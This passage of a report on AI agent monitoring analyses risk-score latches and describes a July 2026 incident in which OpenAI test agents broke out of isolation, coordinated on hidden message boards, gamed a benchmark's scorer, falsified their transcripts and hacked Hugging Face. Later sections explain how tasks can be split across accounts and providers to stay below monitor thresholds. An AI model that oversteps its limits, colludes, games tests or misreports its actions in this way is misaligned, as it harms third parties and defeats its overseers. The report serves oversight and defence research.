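The rules will miss some unauthorised actions, and for those the system relies on the checker. If the checker catches each iteration that contains such an action with probability at least *δ*, and every catch stops the run, there will be at most 1/*δ* such iterations on average. The full limit is

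expected unauthorised actions ≤ *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/*δ*.

With a budget of 3, at most two actions between checks and a 50% chance of detection, the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8, however many iterations the run has. The limit doesn't account for how serious each action is, and a single irreversible payment could ruin a company. It also depends on *δ* staying above zero against every attack. The developers tried 18 adaptive variants of their attacks, and the lowest rate at which the system stopped or contained an attempt was 50.8%. That minimum was 39.2% when the checker ran on the same model that writes the agent's output. They acknowledge that these rates don't measure *δ* directly.

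This calculation does not include the latch, which limits how often a blocked action becomes available again. The budget limits the damage if the agent takes such actions anyway.

### What the tests measured

To isolate the effect of decay, the developers ran the full system three times on the same 200 tasks, changing only the rule for the total. Each attack run had ten iterations. The system recorded evidence of 0.8 early in the run, and after one, two or four quiet iterations, the agent received a task that the total was supposed to block. An attack succeeded if the agent completed that task.

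| Rule for the total | One quiet iteration | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again each iteration | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decays by a factor of 0.7 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When decay lowered the total risk score from 0.560 to 0.392, attack success rose from 0% to 97.0%. This confirms that the program follows the formula, but it barely tests how well the system would recognise an attack, since the developers supplied the evidence. The blocked task was also harmless in itself. The agent completed the matching tasks in clean runs at almost the same rate, so the 97% measures how often it finishes such a task when nothing stops it.

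The overall test had 1,000 attack runs, 200 for each of five kinds of violation. None of the tasks contained suspicious wording. One attack (0.1%) succeeded with the complete system, while 88.4% to 97.6% succeeded with the five baselines. The agent still completed 96.9% of the matching clean tasks, compared with 97.4% without safeguards.

The developers had designed each kind of violation to test one component, and removing that component let nearly all the attacks through:

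| Violation | Component | Attack success, full system | Without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejected task returns without new approval | Intake check | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Someone alters saved notes after a crash | Memory check | 0.0% | 96.0% |
| A reported result contradicts the tool records | Checker | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| A risky task follows a warning after a pause | Risk total | 0.0% | 97.0% |
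| A finished task runs again | Governor | 0.5% | 97.0% |

Without the governor, attacks that waited after a warning also succeeded 97.0% of the time, which the developers had not predicted. The latch had kept the total high, but no component acted on it.

The 0.1% is less impressive because the violations match the components so closely. Most of the baselines had no access to the records that revealed the violations, so they had little chance of catching them. Four of the five let through 97.6% of attacks. One of those four was the agent with no safeguards, so the other three did no better than having none. The fifth baseline, a checker that read only the agent's final answer, reduced attack success by 9.2 percentage points but also reduced the completion of clean tasks by 9.6 points. It blocked attacks and harmless work about equally often, as the first formal result predicts. A capable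 model with access to all the same records would have been a fairer comparison, but the developers did not test one.

The tasks came from a safety benchmark with simulated tools, and the comparison used one random seed and one combination of models. The developers describe the main test as a check of the system's rules, not an estimate of its performance on new attacks. They did use held-out tasks for the test in which safeguards that reset let through 6.2% of attacks. In that test, the complete system let through none of 485 attacks at each length. This is better evidence, but those attacks left traces inside single iterations and would have been easier for an ordinary monitor to notice.

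### What a latch costs

The developers also tested an attacker whose only aim was to trigger the latch. The complete system did not finish all its work in any run, while the baselines did so in 90.7% to 100% of theirs. The results list no escalations to a human operator, so apparently nobody would have received a request to help. Under ordinary conditions, the system had finished every clean run and never halted one by mistake.

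Accidental triggers could have the same effect. If harmless work triggers a latch in 0.1% of iterations, and these errors are independent, about 9.5% of hundred-iteration runs and 63% of thousand-iteration runs will end up locked. Because the risk compounds, an error rate that seems negligible for one iteration can make a permanent latch unusable in a long run.

Information-flow control has a similar problem. This older security method attaches labels such as "confidential" to data and blocks actions that would send labelled data to the wrong place. Anything the agent produces from confidential data is also labelled confidential. This spread of labels, which researchers call label creep, eventually makes the system block a lot of harmless work.

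In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) asked how much of this lost usefulness could be prevented by better design. They simulated groups of agents sharing tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. When agents passed information through a central coordinator, the coordinator picked up every agent's labels. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a task, the loss was about five percentage points higher than when agents communicated directly.

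Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But twenty agents that can all talk to one another have 190 connections to monitor, compared with ten for five agents. Labels still spread somewhat even when each agent communicated only with those whose results it needed. Gregory and colleagues conclude that even a well-designed system needs a way to remove labels.

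The same reasoning suggests a narrow latch. If a warning about a payment tool blocks only payments, a false alarm doesn't interrupt the agent's other work. LoopHarness partly does this, since it can block particular tasks at one threshold and stop the whole run at a higher one. A narrow latch still needs a way to be released, or the payments will stay blocked.

### Who may clear an alarm

LoopHarness's developers argue that elapsed time alone should never release a latch. They call for explicit, authenticated clearance of limited scope, meaning that an identified person with the right authority releases a particular block. They did not build or test such a procedure, so their results show what goes wrong without one but not how well it would work.

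The main difficulty is stopping an attacker or the agent from producing the clearance. *Silence is endorsement* reports that monitors are more likely to approve a risky action if the text merely claims that someone has authorised it. Summaries make this worse because they often omit that nobody has verified the claim. When a request passed through a summariser and a memory module before it reached the monitor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of risky actions. Instructions to reject unverified claims did not reliably help, because some models still accepted the claims and others began to refuse legitimate requests. The paper proposes storing the origin of every authorisation in a separate data field that stays attached to the claim.

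Other designs don't let the model make the decision. Wang and colleagues' *ClawSentry* accepts new permissions only through channels reserved for the operator, so text from a web page or an email can't grant any. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to the passages that support a release, but the model's explanation can't authorise the release. *APPA* (2026) lets labels become less strict only up to a limit declared in advance. The model may influence which recovery method the system tries, but it "cannot manufacture authorization".

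*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a formal language for describing agents in which a program can mark untrusted data as trusted, a step called endorsement. If untrusted data influenced the decision to endorse, the result remains untrusted. If a latch followed this rule, a clearance would have no effect when the suspicious document had itself caused the agent to request and approve it. Endorsing data also doesn't make it less confidential, so an operator who confirms that a file is genuine hasn't agreed to its publication.

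The date of an approval matters too. In one of LoopHarness's tests, a rejected task came back with an authentic approval issued before the rejection. The system required a newer one because the old approval wasn't evidence that anyone had considered the reason for the rejection.

All of this takes people's time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that human authorisation can support such exceptions, and that newer methods try to reduce the number of requests. If a company has 1,000 hundred-iteration runs a day and 9.5% lock by mistake, its staff will have to clear about 95 false alarms a day. Axelsson's warning applies here too, since people who approve nearly every request may soon stop reading them.

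The reviewer also has to find out what caused the alarm. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the agent's files, lowering the risk total removes the warning but leaves the instruction in place. Someone needs to delete or restore the affected file first, or the next iteration will start with the same planted text and a clean score.

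## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a separate task and meant to keep them isolated, but the agents found a way to exchange messages and began to work together. In the espionage and distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported, by contrast, people had divided the work.

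Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what the agents did, based on messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

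These accounts are relevant to three claims, each of which needs its own proof: that the agents shared work, that sharing made them harder to detect, and that they shared work to avoid detection.

### From a note to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can use a given software flaw to break into a program. As proof, the agent has to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks are probably impossible, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could reach an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave notes there for other agents.

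| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking for a missing file | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the store | A security tool detected port scanning; staff found the message board but advised that the test could continue |
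| 4–6 July | Heavy use made the store crash | Staff found the intrusion and replaced the store, which erased the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards, a day after testing resumed | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private data and code | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool detected unusual account activity, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
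| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company |

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

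### What the monitors were watching

OpenAI had security tools that monitored its networks and accounts. It also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but OpenAI says these had mainly covered internal coding work, not research tests like ExploitGym. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability.

The technical report doesn't say whether the security tools judged each event separately or combined events from many agents, so the incident is not a test of a stateful monitor. Some staff did notice the joint activity early. On 27 June, responders found the message board and linked it to ExploitGym.

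OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the board existed or that the communication mattered. Staff had already come across parts of the problem in May, June and July, but apparently nobody had put the findings together. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The alert on 19 July came almost eleven days after the first message on a new board and almost eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before the alert.

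Hugging Face used a language model to sort through its security signals and says "the correlation of those signals" revealed the break-in. This is the incident's clearest case of combined evidence raising an alarm. The company doesn't explain how it grouped the signals or how long the alarm took to go off.

Hugging Face had one advantage over OpenAI, as the agents' separate efforts all converged on its systems. Javed and Paxson's detector used the same advantage when it counted failed logins across a whole site. Hugging Face could detect the attack without knowing how many agents were involved, and its first statement attributed everything to one "autonomous AI agent system". It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, according to its technical timeline.

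### Evidence that the agents shared work

The evidence that the agents worked together is very strong. Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. They could also see what other agents did after reading a message.

The agent that started the main board concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a larger budget. The new agent then coordinated much of the work, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with the new agent.

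Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others, for instance by ending their runs early so that a script they left behind could report how the scoring worked. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it.

No person divided this work, but OpenAI's training had made the division more likely. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. It found that agents had also learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this behavior. This may explain why replacing the store in July had so little effect. Staff erased the messages, but the model had been trained while an earlier board was available, and its agents set up a new one within two days.

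Agents can also build on earlier work without exchanging messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store, including a stolen key, and used it to regain administrator access. The key had been stolen six days earlier in other test runs. Nobody had planned the delay, but a monitor that reset with each run would still have had no record of the theft.

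Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Most of these cases may not have involved cooperation between agents, but Wijk and colleagues mention that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents too.

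### Did sharing make the agents harder to detect?

Sharing did scatter the evidence across transcripts. For example, one agent stole a Hugging Face credential, and another took it from the board and used it to read protected data. A monitor that read only the second agent's transcript would have had to work out where the credential came from.

The investigators also had trouble finding all the agents involved. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the main board, and the transcripts it found covered well over 95% of the messages. The first search had also included the board's name, but neither report explains why it missed so much.

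The second search suggests that grouping by a shared channel could be useful. It might also produce few false alarms, because hardly anyone used that part of the store for its intended purpose. Wijk and colleagues judged from an initial inspection that fewer than 5% of the entries other than messages came from ordinary use. But a monitor can group by a channel only after someone has discovered it, and the agents also used several other channels.

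In other ways, sharing made the agents easier to detect. Their traffic crashed the store in July, which led staff to discover the intrusion, and the board kept a detailed record of their plans.

Many agents also looked dangerous individually. OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a separate system that reviews individual actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript it checked. If these results are right, OpenAI could have caught the attack without combining evidence from different agents. However, the company ran these checks with hindsight and published no false-positive rates.

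The delay in detection therefore doesn't show that sharing hid the agents, because the lack of a suitable monitor could explain it equally well. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the same monitor on agents that worked together and on agents that attempted a similar attack alone. Neither report includes this comparison.

### Did the agents share work to avoid detection?

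The Decoder described the break-in in July as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were more interested in how the benchmark was scored. They had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
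| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have more than one reason. Information about the scoring seemed to be the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. Avoiding a monitor was not among the reasons in the table.

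The agents did want to hide their cheating from the scoring system. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

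As part of this work, the agents developed a way to falsify their own records by making a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More extensive use of this method could mislead a stateful monitor much as Ptacek and Newsham misled network monitors.

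The two reports seem to disagree about what the agents managed to alter. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, while Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the monitors receive a different record from those transcripts, but neither report says that they do.

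Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. They rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and the clearest examples of this involved misleading descriptions attached to malicious files or code. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been exploring what it could do.

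The agents therefore worked together on ways to hide cheating, but no published evidence shows that they divided the work to make each agent look less suspicious. One agent considered keeping a method off the board, partly because wider use might lead to a fix. Its reasoning is hard to interpret, but it seems to have treated sharing as a risk.

This is weaker evidence than a thorough human reading would provide. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. It often took the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

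### What METR could not examine

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the break-in on 19 July. Nearly all their material came from the last week of that period.

They could not test whether the research model's agents would behave differently under a monitor, because OpenAI had deactivated the model. Their agreement also excluded assessing the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. As a result, the account of what OpenAI's monitors detected, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

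OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report and limited how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package store from its research sandboxes and tightened their internet access. It also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine sequences of actions as well as single ones, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they combine evidence from different agents.

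OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes pausing the default, whereas in June the responders let the test run. It could interrupt a lot of legitimate research if false alarms are common.

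OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs. Such a rule might have helped more in June than a better detector, because the staff on call had already found the message board.

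## How long AI providers keep records and how they check identity

Wijk and colleagues could follow work from one agent to another because OpenAI still had the agents' transcripts. AI companies keep much less of what their customers send. They delete most of it after a fixed period, and many business customers have contracts under which the company stores nothing. Without a record of one session, a monitor can't compare that session with later ones.

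### Ordinary and flagged traffic

This section compares the companies' published terms as of early December 2026. When customers' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through its API, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people. According to its *Additional usage policies*, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days.

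Google Cloud customers have different terms, set out in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most Gemini models, Google logs prompts only if an automatic classifier has found suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a master agreement are exempt by default. For a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

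Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that conversations with most models are not stored by default, although 30-day storage is labelled "standard" in the setting that turns it on. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention contract. Its business terms also allow it to keep the conversation's safety scores for up to seven years. Anthropic sets the same limits for consumers.

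| Service | Ordinary traffic | Flagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed for protection |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period given |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Not logged | Up to 90 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | Not kept by default | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic API, most capable models | 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |

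Keeping only flagged traffic works poorly against split attacks. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, each step scored 0.2, so a classifier that looked for single dangerous requests would flag none of them. The provider would then have no stored scores to add up. Keeping scores for seven years helps against a customer who has already been caught once, but not against one whose requests all look ordinary.

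The storage period also limits how far back a monitor can look. If someone sends one part of a task each week, a 30-day store holds at most five parts and a 55-day store at most eight. A provider could delete the text and keep a running total, which takes up almost no space, but a monitor that rereads earlier requests needs the text itself.

### What zero retention removes

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI and Anthropic grant ZDR only to customers they approve. A monitor can't read other conversations, but it can often still read the whole of the current one, because software that uses an API usually resends the earlier messages with each request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the company's existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually.

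The provider still has account and billing records, so it may notice that two accounts share a payment method, but it can't compare the accounts' past requests.

Anthropic decided this was not enough for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days of storage for what it calls Covered Models. Its *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from that date, their 5.1 versions from 31 August and their 5.2 versions from 9 November. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as a jailbreak that tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

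Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers found data retention hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Law firms and drug companies hold material that only certain people may read. Other customers would have had to change their contracts and tell their own clients that a new company would hold their data.

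OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, when it released Fable 5.1 in early September. The Stack noted that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but could keep it in their own cloud accounts.

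In both designs, the customer can hold the records under its own encryption keys while the provider's automated systems search them for patterns across sessions. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the details and can share them with OpenAI in an appeal. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff review them.

Neither announcement gives a recall or a false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many more attacks the longer memory catches.

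Anthropic's design works best when the customer is honest. If someone has stolen a bank's login, the bank can act on the alert and will want to. But if the customer is a front for the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic partly protects against this by choosing which customers are eligible and running its real-time classifiers on everyone's traffic.

Different customers may also be harder to link. Suppose two companies each hold half of a divided task in their own storage. If each half looks harmless, neither store produces an alert, and the provider has no text to compare. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the dangers it wants to detect, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether the system can combine records from different customers.

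OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires them to. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

### The same model through another company's cloud

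Many businesses use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a company other than the model's developer may hold the records. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers of Amazon's Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic to use it. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that "the broker is now a passthrough." InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that this data had stayed with Amazon for all earlier models.

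According to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon now stores all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, reviews flagged material itself and shares none of it with the companies that make the models. Customers eligible for Anthropic's new safeguards can use the models with zero retention until 31 December 2026.

Google and Anthropic give conflicting terms for Fable 5 on Google Cloud. Google requires customers to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud.

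The record-keeping rules for OpenAI's models also depend on the seller. Amazon keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Google logs all prompts and responses for the GPT models it classes as "Advanced AI", unless OpenAI has approved an exemption. Google could therefore search up to 30 days of requests that nobody had found suspicious at the time, while Amazon could not.

If an attacker uses Claude through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, three companies may each hold part of the evidence. Grouping requests by account won't connect those parts, because the attacker has a separate account with each company.

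### What an identity check can establish

Even a complete record is hard to use if one person can easily pose as many customers. The simplest obstacle is phone verification, and Anthropic rejects any number already used to verify another Claude account.

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations in April 2025. Biometric Update reported that one identity document could initially verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. The person needs an original government document and sometimes has to take a selfie. Businesses may have to provide registration papers, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

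According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for similar proof of identity in a few situations, such as when a user wants access to certain capabilities. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for instance to decide an appeal.

The strictest checks are for cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift in April from restricting what models do to verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and individuals can apply only for the one called Defense Access. Google admits selected organisations to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

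| Programme | Who may get in | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Advanced security work with fewer interruptions |
| Anthropic, other two tiers | Organisations that use the API or Claude Enterprise | Further levels of access for security work |
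| Fairwind | Governments, healthcare providers, telecoms and other selected partners | Early access to advanced Gemini models |

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check for companies that apply to Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get the key.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account when they apply, and the passkey then makes it much harder for someone else to take over the account. Neither reveals what the person intends to do, who is paying them or where the answers will go. Business checks have the same limit, because a shell company, like the one MiniMax allegedly used, can have genuine registration papers.

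Two verified accounts may also belong to colleagues working on the same attack. A provider can infer that two people are involved, but not that they are acting independently.

Identity checks make it harder to split a task across accounts. If every account required a different person's documents, whoever ran the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba case would have needed 25,000 real or stolen identities. But most ordinary accounts don't require documents. The checks mainly protect abilities that a provider restricts, and someone who can divide a task into harmless-looking requests may never need those abilities.

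Vetted access often comes with conditions that make monitoring easier. Daybreak members may not resell access or use it to serve their own customers, so an approved account shouldn't contain requests from thousands of unrelated people. Organisations using the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber must connect from network addresses they have registered, and their projects with zero retention must use Private Safety Processing. Anthropic says an earlier version of its programme required customers to turn on data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, the programme is now open only to customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

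OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published evidence of how much misuse these checks prevent. The checks can fail. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, but did not say how many there were. Anthropic asks for identity documents only in limited cases, so the distillation campaigns are not a fair test of these checks.

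### The case against long memory and broad linking

Most stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and anything a company stores can leak or end up in court. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had none of their conversations to preserve.

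The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how long companies can keep personal data, though it doesn't set a number of days. A company must collect the data for a stated purpose, must not reuse it for an incompatible one, and must not keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A provider can more easily defend a retention period based on how long real attacks last than a plan to keep everything in case it becomes useful. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which could matter if a provider automatically closes accounts based only on a risk total.

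Linking requests can be unfair to users even when providers keep records only briefly. A university or mobile network may put hundreds of people behind one network address, and a monitor that groups requests by address adds their scores together. In the earlier example, fifty harmless requests were enough to reach the threshold, so if 500 people share an address, they reach it when one in ten sends a single request. Grouping by content instead can combine the scores of strangers who ask about the same subject.

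Under their terms, providers delete ordinary traffic after weeks and keep only flagged material for longer. This reduces how much private text they store, but it also deletes the weak evidence that a split attack leaves.

Providers can also study conversations in groups. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system converts the summaries into vectors, groups similar ones and has a model describe each group. It then drops groups that are too small and checks for any remaining private information. Analysts can learn what many people are doing without reading what any one person wrote. Anthropic reported that Clio had revealed a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

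Clio's privacy protection limits its use against small attacks. If the system hides groups with fewer than a set number of accounts, it also hides any attack that uses fewer accounts than that. Investigators have to identify the accounts in a suspicious group to ban them, so enforcement needs an exception to the anonymity. Clio can only analyse stored conversations, so it cannot cover traffic under a strict zero-retention contract.

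Google may create "anonymized shingles" from traffic to its most restricted model. It doesn't explain the method, but in computer science, shingles are short, overlapping pieces of text that a program can compare without keeping the original in readable form. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = (shingles that both texts contain) / (different shingles in the two texts combined).

A ten-word sentence has eight three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle changes three shingles and leaves five the same, so the similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45. Comparing shingles is useful for finding the same instruction across many accounts, as in Alibaba's requests, but it would reveal little about a task whose parts are worded differently.

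Technical protections can also reduce how much customers need to trust a provider. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the machine's operator while a program processes it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

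Appeals are difficult because a provider that can't read the conversation can't tell whether the alarm was false, so the customer has to give up some privacy to prove its innocence. Someone whom a monitor has linked to strangers can't easily dispute the link, because the provider can't show them the strangers' requests. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule an identity check decision or explain the details behind it. Anthropic has one form for people who fail its identity check and another for banned users who want to appeal.

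### Tasks split between companies

A provider's records cover only the use of its own services. Zhipu used models from two American companies, and neither could have reconstructed Zhipu's project alone, even if both had kept every request forever.

Companies can close some of this gap by sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A provider that receives technical indicators, like those Anthropic shared, can search its own records for them. This works only if the attacker reused something that matches the indicators and the provider still has the relevant records.

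Sharing customers' conversations would be much harder to justify. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for giving personal data to another company, and its own contracts may forbid it. Competitors who agree on which customers to refuse could also face antitrust scrutiny.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyber threat. They must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. Congress let the law expire at the end of September 2025 and temporarily revived it in November. Congress designed the law for attacks on computer systems, so it is less clear how far it would cover a list of accounts whose users had asked only harmless-looking questions.

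No sharing agreement covers a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and use it without an account. The developer doesn't receive the prompts, so it can't log them.

Suppose an attacker sends four steps of the ten-step task to one provider, four to another and two to a local model. Each provider's total is 0.8, below the threshold of 1.0. If the two companies combined their records, the total would be 1.6, enough to raise an alarm, but it would still omit the 0.4 from the local steps. The attacker also chooses which steps to keep local, and would have good reason to choose the most incriminating ones. Those steps may leave no evidence until they affect a target, whose owner would then have to detect them without help from any AI provider.
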